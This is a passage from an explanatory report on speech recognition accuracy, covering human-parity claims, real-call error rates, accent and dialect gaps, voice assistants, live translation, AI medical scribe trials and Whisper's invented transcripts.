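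Saon and colleagues at IBM thought 5.9% was high and ran their own measurement. Three transcribers with good track records learned the test's conventions and then worked separately, playing the audio three or four times. A fourth person checked each transcript, and IBM reported the result of the transcriber who made the fewest errors.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, ordinary commercial work (Microsoft) | 5.9% | 11.3% |
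| People, careful work (IBM) | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system, revised paper | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Choosing the best of three people by their scores on the test itself slightly understates human error. The three checked transcripts had average error rates of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome. The CallHome average is still far below the 11.3% human error rate used for the parity claim, so on CallHome the claim depended on comparing the machine with people who transcribed in a hurry.

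Many of the extra human errors were missing words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times on CallHome, and IBM's best transcriber left it out 20 times. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, suggest that IBM's transcribers did better partly because they could hear the whole conversation. Stolcke and Droppo, both Microsoft researchers, call human accuracy a moving target, since one could always add more transcribers or let them confer.

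The right human figure for comparison depends on the decision. A firm choosing between software and its usual transcription company should compare the software with ordinary commercial work, as Microsoft did. Someone who wants to know whether machines understand speech as well as people do should use the figure for careful human transcription.

In August 2017 Microsoft announced a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, which matched IBM's careful transcriber. The announcement included no new figure for CallHome. Microsoft said computers still fell short of human level in noisy rooms with distant microphones, on accented speech, and on speaking styles and languages with little training data. Beaver's *Is AI at human parity yet?* (2022) notes that Microsoft's speech group also acknowledged in talks that parity on one test is not parity everywhere.

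### Fifty real customer-service calls

*WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three leading commercial systems on 50 real calls to businesses, and also on Switchboard and CallHome. Because the systems were the same each time, differences in their results across the three sets of calls come from the material rather than the software. Most of the team worked at Avaya, which sells call-centre technology.

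| System | Switchboard | CallHome | Real calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.6% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 16.5% |

The best published WER on Switchboard was then about 5%, about 11.5 points lower than system 3's WER on real calls. Almost half of that gap was already present when system 3 transcribed Switchboard. Researchers usually give their systems recordings already cut into utterances, whereas Szymański and colleagues supplied five-minute stretches and left each system to find the speech. A research system can also learn typical wording from conversations like those in the test, while a commercial product has to handle any subject.

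The rest of the gap came from the calls. Results on CallHome would have predicted it well, because each system's WER on CallHome was within 0.7 points of its WER on the real calls. For forecasting call-centre performance in 2016, Microsoft's 11.0% on CallHome was a better guide than its 5.8% on Switchboard, although even 11.0% was too optimistic for a product.

The sample is small, with 2.2 hours of speech from five kinds of business. For legal reasons the team could not name the products or publish the calls, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

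### What makes real speech harder

Specialist words may help explain the gap. The systems had error rates of 21–22% on booking calls and 18–23% on calls to telecoms companies, compared with 14–17% for one of the two insurance businesses. Booking and telecoms calls contain more dates, sums of money, places and product names, according to Szymański and colleagues, and companies need those words to act on a call. The telephone line does not explain the gap, since Switchboard also consists of telephone calls. Overlapping talk probably explains little of it, because the team recorded the agent and the customer separately.

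Accents also affect accuracy. The standard tests included almost no people who speak English as a second language, and Beaver cites average error rates of 32–59% for these speakers on commercial services in 2021.

To measure noise, echo and compression one at a time, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, distorted the same recordings in different ways and ran them through seven current systems. These are the average error rates for English:

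| Recording | Read aloud | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undistorted | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Standard phone compression (G.711) | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Echoing room | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Overloaded microphone | 15.6% | 30.6% |

The average error rate was about 16 points higher for conversation than for reading, a larger increase than any distortion in the table caused. Some of that increase may come from other differences between the two sets of recordings. Another distortion, which inserted short stretches of noise between phrases, raised the average for conversation to 87.6%, probably because some systems wrote words that nobody had said.

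Finally, systems do best on material like their training data. Saon and colleagues trained IBM's system on 1,960 hours of Switchboard-style calls and only 15 hours of CallHome. They also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training recordings. This is a more serious objection to the Switchboard scores, because a system might have learned those speakers' voices.

Stolcke and Droppo checked this with the four new speakers. Microsoft's system had a higher error rate on them (7.5%) than on the others (5.9%). But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, had a similar gap (7.7% and 6.0%), so the four were probably harder to understand. With so few speakers, the check can't rule out a small advantage, but it makes a large one unlikely.

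### How an average hides a group

An overall WER of 20% could mean that every user gets about 20%, or that most do better and some get transcripts they can't use. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) found something closer to the second. The study tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on clips from interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matched for length and for the speaker's age and gender.

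The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with WERs of 27% and 15%. If a transcript is unusable when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips had unusable transcripts.

Suppose a product has these error rates, 10% of its users get the results of the study's Black speakers, and all users talk the same amount.

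average WER = 0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 19% = 20.6%

unusable transcripts = 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 1.6% = 3.7%

The product fails a tenth of its users almost one time in four, and they get about 60% of all failures. But the overall failure rate of 3.7% may look tolerable, and the average error rate is only 1.6 points worse than the majority's. If a new version halved the majority's errors and did nothing for that tenth, the average error rate would still fall by two fifths, to about 12%.

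The difference in the study seems to follow dialect more than race. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few features of African American English, and their median WER was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. Speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, used the most, and their median WER was 38%. The racial gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to the part of the software that interprets sounds.

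Grammar also affects error rates. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) compared two common features of the dialect across five models. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the WER of an utterance more than shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test". Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

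The wider evidence on accents is similar. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The gap averaged between 9 and 26 points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two sets.

This comparison somewhat overstates the problem for a customer who can choose a system, because it uses the worst-served accent each time and several of the 16 systems were built for other purposes, such as covering more than a thousand languages. But choosing well doesn't remove the gap. In one of the two sets where it had narrowed, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had an error rate 10 points higher on that accent than on American English.

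### How far the gap had closed by 2026

The main public ranking is the Open ASR Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face hosts. It averages WER over material such as audiobooks, meetings, company earnings calls and parliamentary speeches. In March 2026, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) listed 86 systems. The lowest WER was 5.4% on short English clips and 7.3% on long recordings.

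*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that the leader's average had fallen to about 4.4% by November. It puts top performance at about 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech.

That range is close to the 5.8% and 11.0% that Microsoft reported for Switchboard and CallHome. General-purpose systems therefore took about ten years to roughly match, on varied conversation, the error rates that a specially built system had reached on two telephone tests. The comparison is rough, because the recordings differ and the leaderboard removes fillers such as "um" before scoring. The upper end of the range is well above the 6.8% that IBM's careful transcriber achieved on CallHome.

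The public scores may also overstate how well systems perform. In May 2026 Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* announced private test recordings in several accents, to guard against developers tuning their systems to the public ones. The default ranking still excludes the private recordings.

Harrington and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper, which had a WER of 6.7% on the leaderboard, on unfamiliar speech from 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each man had his own microphone in a quiet room, and the system processed one voice at a time. Errors still made up about 10% of the transcripts, even though the researchers counted a garbled phrase as one error where WER would count several. The system got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and transcribed "Gurmukhi", the name of a script, as "good monkey".

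Most of the wrong words (88.5%) changed the meaning. About a quarter changed it but still made sense and sounded like what the man had said, which makes them hard to catch. The researchers, who have extensive training in phonetics, missed several errors in their first rounds of checking. This weakens the usual safeguard in police and health work, which is to have a person review the transcript.

The best current systems would probably have an error rate below 16.5% on the 50 customer-service calls from 2020. But the average error rate on conversation in Tay and colleagues' test was 19.9%, which suggests that a business that picks an ordinary system, or has difficult recordings, could still see error rates like those of 2020.

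### Hannun's list, nine years later

In the October 2017 article *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, the speech researcher Awni Hannun objected to the parity claims. He compared them to judging a self-driving car after a test in one town on a sunny day without traffic, and listed what remained to be done. Progress since then has been very uneven.

- Accents and background noise were first on the list. Error rates have fallen for most speakers, but the gap between accents remains, and a distant microphone can still nearly quadruple the errors on read speech.
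- Hannun wanted researchers to count misunderstood sentences as well as wrong words. Some now measure whether a transcript preserves the details that matter, and the results are sobering. Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceCodeBench*, checked whether 19 systems correctly wrote down identifiers, commands and similar details in 300 workplace recordings. The best system missed at least one critical detail in nearly a third of them. A system's rank by WER said little about its rank on this test.
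- Several people talking into one microphone is still a hard problem. In 2019, systems had error rates of 46–73% on recordings of dinner parties. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) still uses dinner parties as a test, along with office meetings in which about 30% of the speech overlaps. A system must also work out who said each word, which ordinary WER ignores.
- Echo, compression and the speaker's age were further sources of trouble. Standard phone compression now adds less than a point to the average WER on English conversation. Echo adds 12.
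- Recognisers made little use of context, such as the topic of a conversation or knowledge of the speaker. Here the list was already slightly out of date, because Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, had used the earlier part of the conversation to help predict the next words. By March 2026, six of the top ten systems on the leaderboard contained a large language model, which brings much more knowledge of likely wording. It still may not know a customer's surname.
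- Delay was a problem because the most accurate systems had to wait until the speaker finished. Systems that transcribe during speech are now ordinary products: *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares eleven of them for dictation and measures how long each takes to produce its final text.
- Computing cost has improved the most. Microsoft's 5.8% came from combining several models, the best of which managed only 6.4% alone, and Hannun noted that such combinations are rarely worth their cost in a product. The most accurate system on the leaderboard in March 2026 was a single free model that transcribed 525 seconds of audio per second on one data-centre chip.

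Cheap, fast transcription has made it practical for software to handle customer calls, where the remaining errors are easy to see. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes such systems in telecoms and retail, which often misheard names, order numbers and email addresses, sometimes even when customers spelled them out. Callers who gave their phone number in the requested format had to repeat it, and more of them ended up with a human agent.

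## Voice assistants, live translation and medical notes: speech recognition inside products

Smart speakers, translation apps and software that writes up doctors' appointments can all run on much the same speech recognition. They differ in what they must do with the transcribed words and in their practical results. People have bought hundreds of millions of smart speakers and use them mainly for music and other small requests. Note-writing software has far better evidence behind it, including two randomised trials, and saves clinicians between almost no time and about two minutes per patient.

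### Voice assistants

An assistant such as Amazon's Alexa traditionally works in three steps. First, a recogniser turns the sound into words. A second program works out the kind of request and its details, which engineers call the intent and the slots. For "set a timer for fifteen minutes", the intent is to set a timer and the slot is its length. Finally, the assistant carries out the request, which it can do only if someone has connected it to the right device or service.

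WER measures only transcription, which is a voice assistant's first step. If a user says "set a timer for fifteen minutes" and the recogniser writes "set the timer for fifteen minute", two of the six words are wrong, a WER of 33%, but the assistant still sets the right timer. If it writes "set a timer for fifty minutes", only one word is wrong, a WER of 17%, but the timer goes off 35 minutes late.

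Ye-Yi Wang, Alex Acero and Ciprian Chelba of Microsoft found the same mismatch across a whole system in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (2003). A recogniser contains a language model, which estimates how likely each sequence of words is. At the time, this model usually predicted each word from the two before it. The researchers replaced it with one built to pick out the details of a request. WER rose by 46% in relative terms (equivalent to a rise from 5% to 7.3%), while slot errors fell by as much as 17%. Presumably the new model got more words wrong overall but fewer of the words that the system acted on.

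Better recognition also cannot help with a request that the assistant has no way to fulfil. A harder request, such as moving a restaurant booking, might have success rates of 90% for recognising the words, 70% for identifying the intent and 50% for completing the action. With these invented rates, the assistant would succeed 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 31.5% of the time, and perfect recognition would raise that to 35%.

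People have mostly used voice assistants for simple requests. Amazon counted more than 600 million Alexa devices by early 2025. In *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues analyzed about 259,000 commands from the logs of 170 Alexa and Google Home devices. The most common commands were for playing music, searching, and controlling household devices such as lights. Business Insider reported in 2022 that Alexa was handling a billion interactions a week, most of them simple requests such as playing a song or checking the weather.

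Amazon had hoped to earn money from what people did with their speakers, but it earns nothing when they set a timer. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. A former senior employee told the paper about a worry that the company had hired 10,000 people and built "a smart timer". The loss includes other products, such as Kindles, and doesn't measure how useful the speakers were to their owners. Someone who uses a cheap speaker every day in the kitchen may be getting good value from it. Still, a forecast that the fall in WER would lead to a new way of shopping would have been badly wrong.

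In 2025 Amazon began to replace the old design with Alexa+, which uses large language models to interpret requests. Engineers had to anticipate each kind of request for the old system, but a language model can interpret many that nobody anticipated. Amazon said in early 2026 that people with Alexa+ were having two to three times as many conversations with it as with the original. Most of them had the same speakers and microphones as before, so the increase is weak evidence that poor interpretation of requests, more than poor speech recognition, had been limiting use. The figure comes from the seller, the early users were probably enthusiasts, and we don't know how many of the extra conversations got users what they wanted.

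### Live translation

Most live translation systems transcribe the speech, translate the transcript and then, often, read the result aloud. Any mistake in the transcript goes into the translation. An English reader might guess what had happened when the recogniser turned "Gurmukhi" into "good monkey", because the two sound alike. A Spanish listener would hear a fluent sentence about a good monkey, without the original sounds that hint at the mistake. One remedy is to train a single model to translate directly from the audio, without relying on a transcript that could be wrong. Results so far are mixed. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), by Sara Papi and colleagues, tested both designs on a wide range of material and found separate recognition and translation more reliable overall.

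Human raters at WMT25 scored translations of speech much lower than translations of fiction, which gives a rough sense of how much quality is lost, though the speech was also harder in other ways. There is much less evidence from real conversations. In *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of how hospitals evaluate note-writing software, Ekstrom (2026) calls the evidence from multilingual and interpreter-mediated appointments "notably sparse". People in conversation can ask each other to repeat something, so a system with a mediocre score may work well for two tourists willing to repeat themselves and still be unsafe for explaining a dose of medicine.

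### From dictation to software that listens

Doctors were dictating notes to speech recognition software long before anyone trusted it to follow a conversation. Dictation suits the software because one person speaks deliberately into a nearby microphone and knows what the text should be, but the output still needs checking. In a 2018 study of 217 dictated notes, Li Zhou and colleagues found errors in 7.4% of the words in the software's output, 0.4% after a professional transcriptionist corrected it and 0.3% in the notes that doctors signed.

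An ambient scribe, the newer product, records the whole appointment and drafts the clinical note. A speech recogniser produces a transcript, and a language model picks out what matters and arranges it into a note, which the clinician edits and signs. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, point out that because the software interprets the appointment as well as transcribing it, it can omit details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up. They also warn that a low word error rate (WER) does not show that a scribe is safe.

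Doctors in the United States often spend around two hours a day on notes, so saving even a modest percentage of that time could be worthwhile. Hospitals adopted ambient scribes quickly, mostly before there was good evidence that they worked.

### The trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes one of the two randomised trials, which researchers at UCLA ran for two months from November 2024. They assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its competitor Nabla or their usual methods. The main outcome was the time physicians spent writing each note, as recorded by the computer system. Nabla cut this time by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX cut it by 1.7%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

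UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a fall of 41 seconds. The control group also got faster, by 18 seconds, without any new software. The saving due to Nabla was therefore about 23 seconds per note, rather than the 41 that a before-and-after comparison of the same physicians would have suggested.

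The other trial, at the University of Wisconsin's health system, found a larger effect. In this 24-week trial, described in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants were randomly assigned to receive a product called Abridge in one of three waves. Under this stepped-wedge design, those still waiting served as the comparison group, and everyone eventually got the tool. Participants had to be willing to use the software, so the result may not apply to reluctant colleagues.

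Access to Abridge cut time on notes by about 22 minutes a day (confidence interval 10 to 33 minutes), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The median participant saw 50 patients a week, so the saving was about two minutes per patient if those visits were spread over five days. Work outside normal hours appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but without the highest 3% of observations the fall was only about 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant.

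Two observational studies give a wider view. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got an ambient scribe. Using difference-in-differences, like the eBay research, it found that clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of scheduled appointments, or about 10% less. Roughly half of the raw difference arose because clinicians without a scribe spent more time on notes than before. At most sites clinicians chose whether to take part, so those who got a scribe may have differed from the others in ways the study could not adjust for.

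Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, report that time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient with an AI scribe in Singapore. Trained observers timed nine clinicians through 169 appointments instead of relying on computer logs.

| Study | Clinicians | Time saved on notes | How much clinicians used the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCLA, Nabla (randomised) | 238 across all three groups | 9.5%, or about 23 seconds per note | 29.5% of visits |
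| UCLA, DAX (randomised) | Same trial | 1.7%, not significant | 33.5% of visits |
| Wisconsin, Abridge (randomised) | 66 | About 22 minutes a day | 71% of notes (median) |
| Five health systems (observational) | 8,581, of whom 1,809 had a scribe | 16 minutes per 8 scheduled hours | About 32% of adopters used it in at least half of visits |
| Singapore (observational) | 9 | 48 seconds per patient | All appointments in the scribe sessions |

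Meta-analyses have not settled the size of the effect. Ekstrom cites one that found a reduction in documentation workload of 0.71 standard deviations, with a confidence interval well away from zero. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, another meta-analysis, puts the reduction in documentation time at 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval that runs from a large reduction to a sizeable increase. The two randomised trials are a better guide than either average, because the first meta-analysis found study quality generally low and the second rated its own estimate as low certainty.

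### What the sellers promised

Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot saved an average of five minutes per appointment (Lobentanzer, 2026, *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*). Physicians in UCLA's control group spent less than four and a half minutes on an entire note, so even software that wrote every note perfectly, with no checking, could not have saved them five minutes of note-writing. Lobentanzer allows that the advertised figure may include other parts of the appointment, which would make it more plausible but very hard to check.

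Clinicians' own estimates of the time saved are not much better. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% thought their documentation time had fallen, but their answers had no overall association with how much it had actually changed. Any advertised saving based on a user survey has this problem.

Secondary reports can also exaggerate good results. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* reports that the Wisconsin trial saved 30 minutes of documentation a day, but the trial's figure for notes was 22 minutes. The 30-minute figure matches the trial's estimate for work outside normal hours, which shrank when the extreme observations were excluded.

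Large totals can also mislead when the saving per person is small. Ekstrom reports that Kaiser Permanente's doctors saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation with an ambient scribe. Kaiser had deployed it to more than 7,000 physicians, so the saving was a little over two hours each. Ekstrom gives the period as ten weeks, but it may have been longer.

### Why drafting the note saves so little time

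AI scribes have shown larger time savings in simulated appointments than in real clinics. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that primary care staff in simulations spent 36.3% of the appointment on notes without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69%. The studies in real clinics that reported a percentage found reductions of 10–15% at best.

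Much of the difference is probably due to uneven use. In the UCLA trial physicians used their scribe in only about three visits in ten, and Lobentanzer notes that roughly 15% never used it at all. The 23 seconds saved by Nabla is an average over all notes, including those the physicians wrote as before. If the whole saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which they used it, each of those notes took

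23 / 0.295 ≈ 78 seconds

less, or nearly 30% of the usual time. That is not far below the 36% reduction from human scribes in a study of two emergency departments, which *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* uses as a baseline. Doctors presumably used Nabla where it helped most, so using it everywhere would not save 78 seconds every time.

The larger study had a similar result. Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes per eight scheduled hours, against about 10 for the rest. Some of this gap may arise because people keep using a tool only if it suits their work. In a survey at Mass General Brigham, one of the five health systems, 35% of clinicians said they used the drafts in less than a quarter of visits, and 31% said they used them in at least three quarters (*Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden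 and Burnout*).

Doctors still spend time checking the notes that the software drafts. In a small primary care study, *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, reviewing and editing the draft took time equal to 15.2% of the consultation. The researchers compared this with an estimate that doctors normally spend 30–35% of a consultation at the keyboard, which suggests the software cuts the work by about half. The comparison is rough because they had to discard more than 80% of their recordings of ordinary consultations and rely partly on other people's figures.

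The drafts also tend to be long. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which documentation time fell modestly while the notes grew. Longer notes take longer to check properly and give the next clinician more to read. The time measures above don't include that clinician's reading time.

It is also hard to tell how much checking happens. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* had to leave out 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. Some clinicians had probably accepted the draft unchanged, while others had ignored it or corrected it later in a different program. Editing time alone therefore can't show whether a clinician read a note and found nothing to correct or never read it.

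The software replaced more than typing. Before the Wisconsin trial, 85% of participants used templates, which fill in standard text, and 59% used a dictation product called Fluency Direct, so speech recognition had already saved some of the time that was easiest to save.

### Where the saved time went

In the study of five health systems, clinicians who used ambient scribes had about half a visit more per week, worth some $167 a month in billing per clinician. Their total time on the computer system fell by 13 minutes per eight scheduled hours, slightly less than the 16 minutes saved on notes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians used some of the time saved for other work, such as patients' messages and test results. Work outside normal hours did not change significantly.

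In Singapore, neither the length of the consultation nor the total time per patient changed significantly, but doctors looked at their patients for 77% of the consultation, up from 70%. A patient may well value that more than a shorter visit, and measures of transcription accuracy or time per note would miss it.

The Wisconsin health system saved the most money by using the software to replace virtual scribes, who listen remotely and write notes for a clinician. By January 2026, the number of clinicians with a virtual scribe had fallen from 250 to 35, and costs were down $4.4 million (it is unclear from the presentation whether this figure is annual or cumulative). Because the scribes were expensive, the software could pay for itself even if it saved these clinicians no time.

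### Burnout

The trials found clearer benefits for how clinicians felt. In the Wisconsin trial, a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) describes this as a drop of about a fifth from the starting level. The share of participants with high work exhaustion was 56% before they used the software and 35% with it. Professional fulfilment rose slightly, but not enough to meet the trial's standard for significance.

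At UCLA both products improved a burnout score by about 7%. The group with DAX, which saved no measurable time, reported at least as much relief as the group with Nabla. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, told RheumNow that the modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain the falls in burnout that other studies had found. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than remembering a conversation until there is time to write it down. Clinicians may also answer a survey more positively when their employer has just given them something they wanted. The trials cannot separate these two explanations because clinicians knew which group they were in.

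Studies without a comparison group report large falls in clinician burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the burnout rate among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. At Mass General Brigham, it fell from 50.6% to 29.4% in 42 days. The randomised trials support the direction of these results but give less support to their size, especially at UCLA, where the secondary findings on well-being still need confirmation in larger trials.

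### Errors in the finished notes

UCLA's physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild safety event. In Wisconsin, an automated grader, itself a language model, scored almost 8,000 notes for accuracy, with an average of 4.44 out of 5.

Many notes can contain errors despite such an average. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings made for research, many with actors as patients, and the rest were scripted scenarios. Language models flagged thousands of possible errors, and other models tried to refute them. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error was left unrefuted. Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing the models' verdicts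 and upheld 32 of the 33 unrefuted errors they saw.

Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations after telephone appointments. In one of these appointments, the doctor had said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. A scribe also recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly retracted it. A perfect transcript would not have prevented either mistake, because the software misinterpreted what the clinicians had said.

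The 31.3% depends heavily on what counts as an error. When the researchers changed only the reviewing model's instructions, telling it to be lenient towards the proposed errors, the share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained an error. The 31.3% also includes invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided. Without those, the rate was 24.8%.

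Different ways of counting make the published rates look further apart than they are. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in notes written by a language model. In a note of 25 sentences, if such errors strike independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁵ ≈ 31%

The resemblance to the audit's headline figure is a coincidence, since the two studies counted different things. However, software with a rate of 1.47% of sentences can be just as good as software with a rate of a third of notes.

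Human notes contain errors too. One company found invented or unsupported content in 31% of its AI scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same appointments. In the largest independent comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, 30 raters scored notes without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the notes from eleven AI products below those of human note-takers on every aspect of quality. The human notes were probably better than those a tired doctor writes at the end of a clinic, so the comparison doesn't show whether an AI scribe makes ordinary records worse.

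### Sentences that nobody said

Some errors begin in the recogniser itself. OpenAI released Whisper, a free speech recogniser, in 2022, and many developers built products on it. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke, who had led the earlier study of Black and white speakers, worked with colleagues to test it on more than 13,000 short clips. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and by others for comparison. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that 38% of these inventions were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations between people.

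The average WER barely registers this. Suppose that the clips average 20 words, that Whisper adds ten invented words to 1% of them, and that its WER is otherwise 8%. The inventions raise it by

0.01 × 10 / 20 = 0.005

or half a percentage point, to 8.5%. Developers could more than cancel that by fixing a few missing articles, and the new version would look better while inventing just as much.

WER is undefined for silence because the correct transcript has no words, so the formula divides by zero. Standard tests mostly avoid the problem because researchers cut recordings into utterances beforehand. A device that listens to an entire appointment will pick up typing, footsteps and long pauses, and Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with more silence. The 1% figure is therefore probably too high for ordinary dictation and may be too low for a consultation with a patient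 who struggles to speak.

Whisper's design helps explain why it invents text. It writes a transcript one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the sound and the text so far. When the sound carries little information, the model may continue with likely text. On recordings without speech, it often writes acknowledgements and phrases typical of subtitles, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Because these inventions recur, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiles a list of the most common ones so that software can find and delete them. Such a list will catch stock phrases but not a made-up sentence about a patient's medication.

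*Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that human reviewers can usually recognise invented text in transcripts and filter it out. This is easier when they have the recording. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla had built its medical scribe on a version of Whisper and deleted the original audio, which the company said was for data safety. A doctor who checks the note soon after the appointment can rely on memory, but without the audio nobody can later compare the note with what the patient said.

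### What newer systems have changed

Researchers have found several ways to reduce invented text. *Calm-Whisper* cut it by more than 80% on recordings without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted Whisper's internal activity while it ran. With this adjustment, the largest version wrote text for 27% of the recordings without speech, down from 87%.

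Newer recognisers still invent text for recordings that contain no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about recognising whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, tested several of them on a set of noise recordings. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, two recent Chinese systems, each wrote text for about 25% of the files. The paper's own model, which learns to judge how uncertain a signal is, did so for 4.5%. These percentages can't be compared with Whisper's, because the results depend heavily on the choice of recordings. The same version of Whisper that invented text for 87% of recordings in the test above did so for 40% of non-speech recordings in another team's test.

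Developers have also trained some later models on Whisper's transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* warns that these models, including the smaller Distil-Whisper, may inherit Whisper's faults. But the researchers who built Distil-Whisper found it less prone than Whisper to inventing text on long recordings.

Buyers will have trouble finding out which systems have improved. The adjustment by Aparin and colleagues slightly raised WER on ordinary speech. On a leaderboard that uses WER alone, the adjusted version would rank just below the original, even though it produces far less invented text.

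## Past forecasts for translation and speech, and how they came out

People have been predicting the arrival of machine translation for more than seventy years, so some of their predictions are old enough to check. In 1954 researchers expected it within about five years and were wrong by decades. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted progress in translation and transcription reasonably well, though exactly how well is disputed. A 2020 extrapolation of language-model benchmarks was roughly right about the trend in scores but less reliable about the work the models would take over.

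These forecasts could be wrong about the score, the task, or adoption. A forecast was wrong about the score if test results rose faster or slower than expected. It was wrong about the task if a system got the expected score but couldn't do the work that the score was supposed to represent. It was wrong about adoption if people didn't use a system that could do the work, or if they found a use for one long before it could do the work well.

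### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, an IBM 701 computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called this "an unqualified success". IBM developed the system with linguists at Georgetown University. It had a dictionary of 250 Russian words and six rules for choosing between meanings, changing word order, and adding or dropping words.

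Each rule worked through codes attached to dictionary entries. The Russian word *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of". When the machine reached *o*, a code made it check the previous word. If that word was *nauka* ("science"), a second code made it select "of", which gave "science of".

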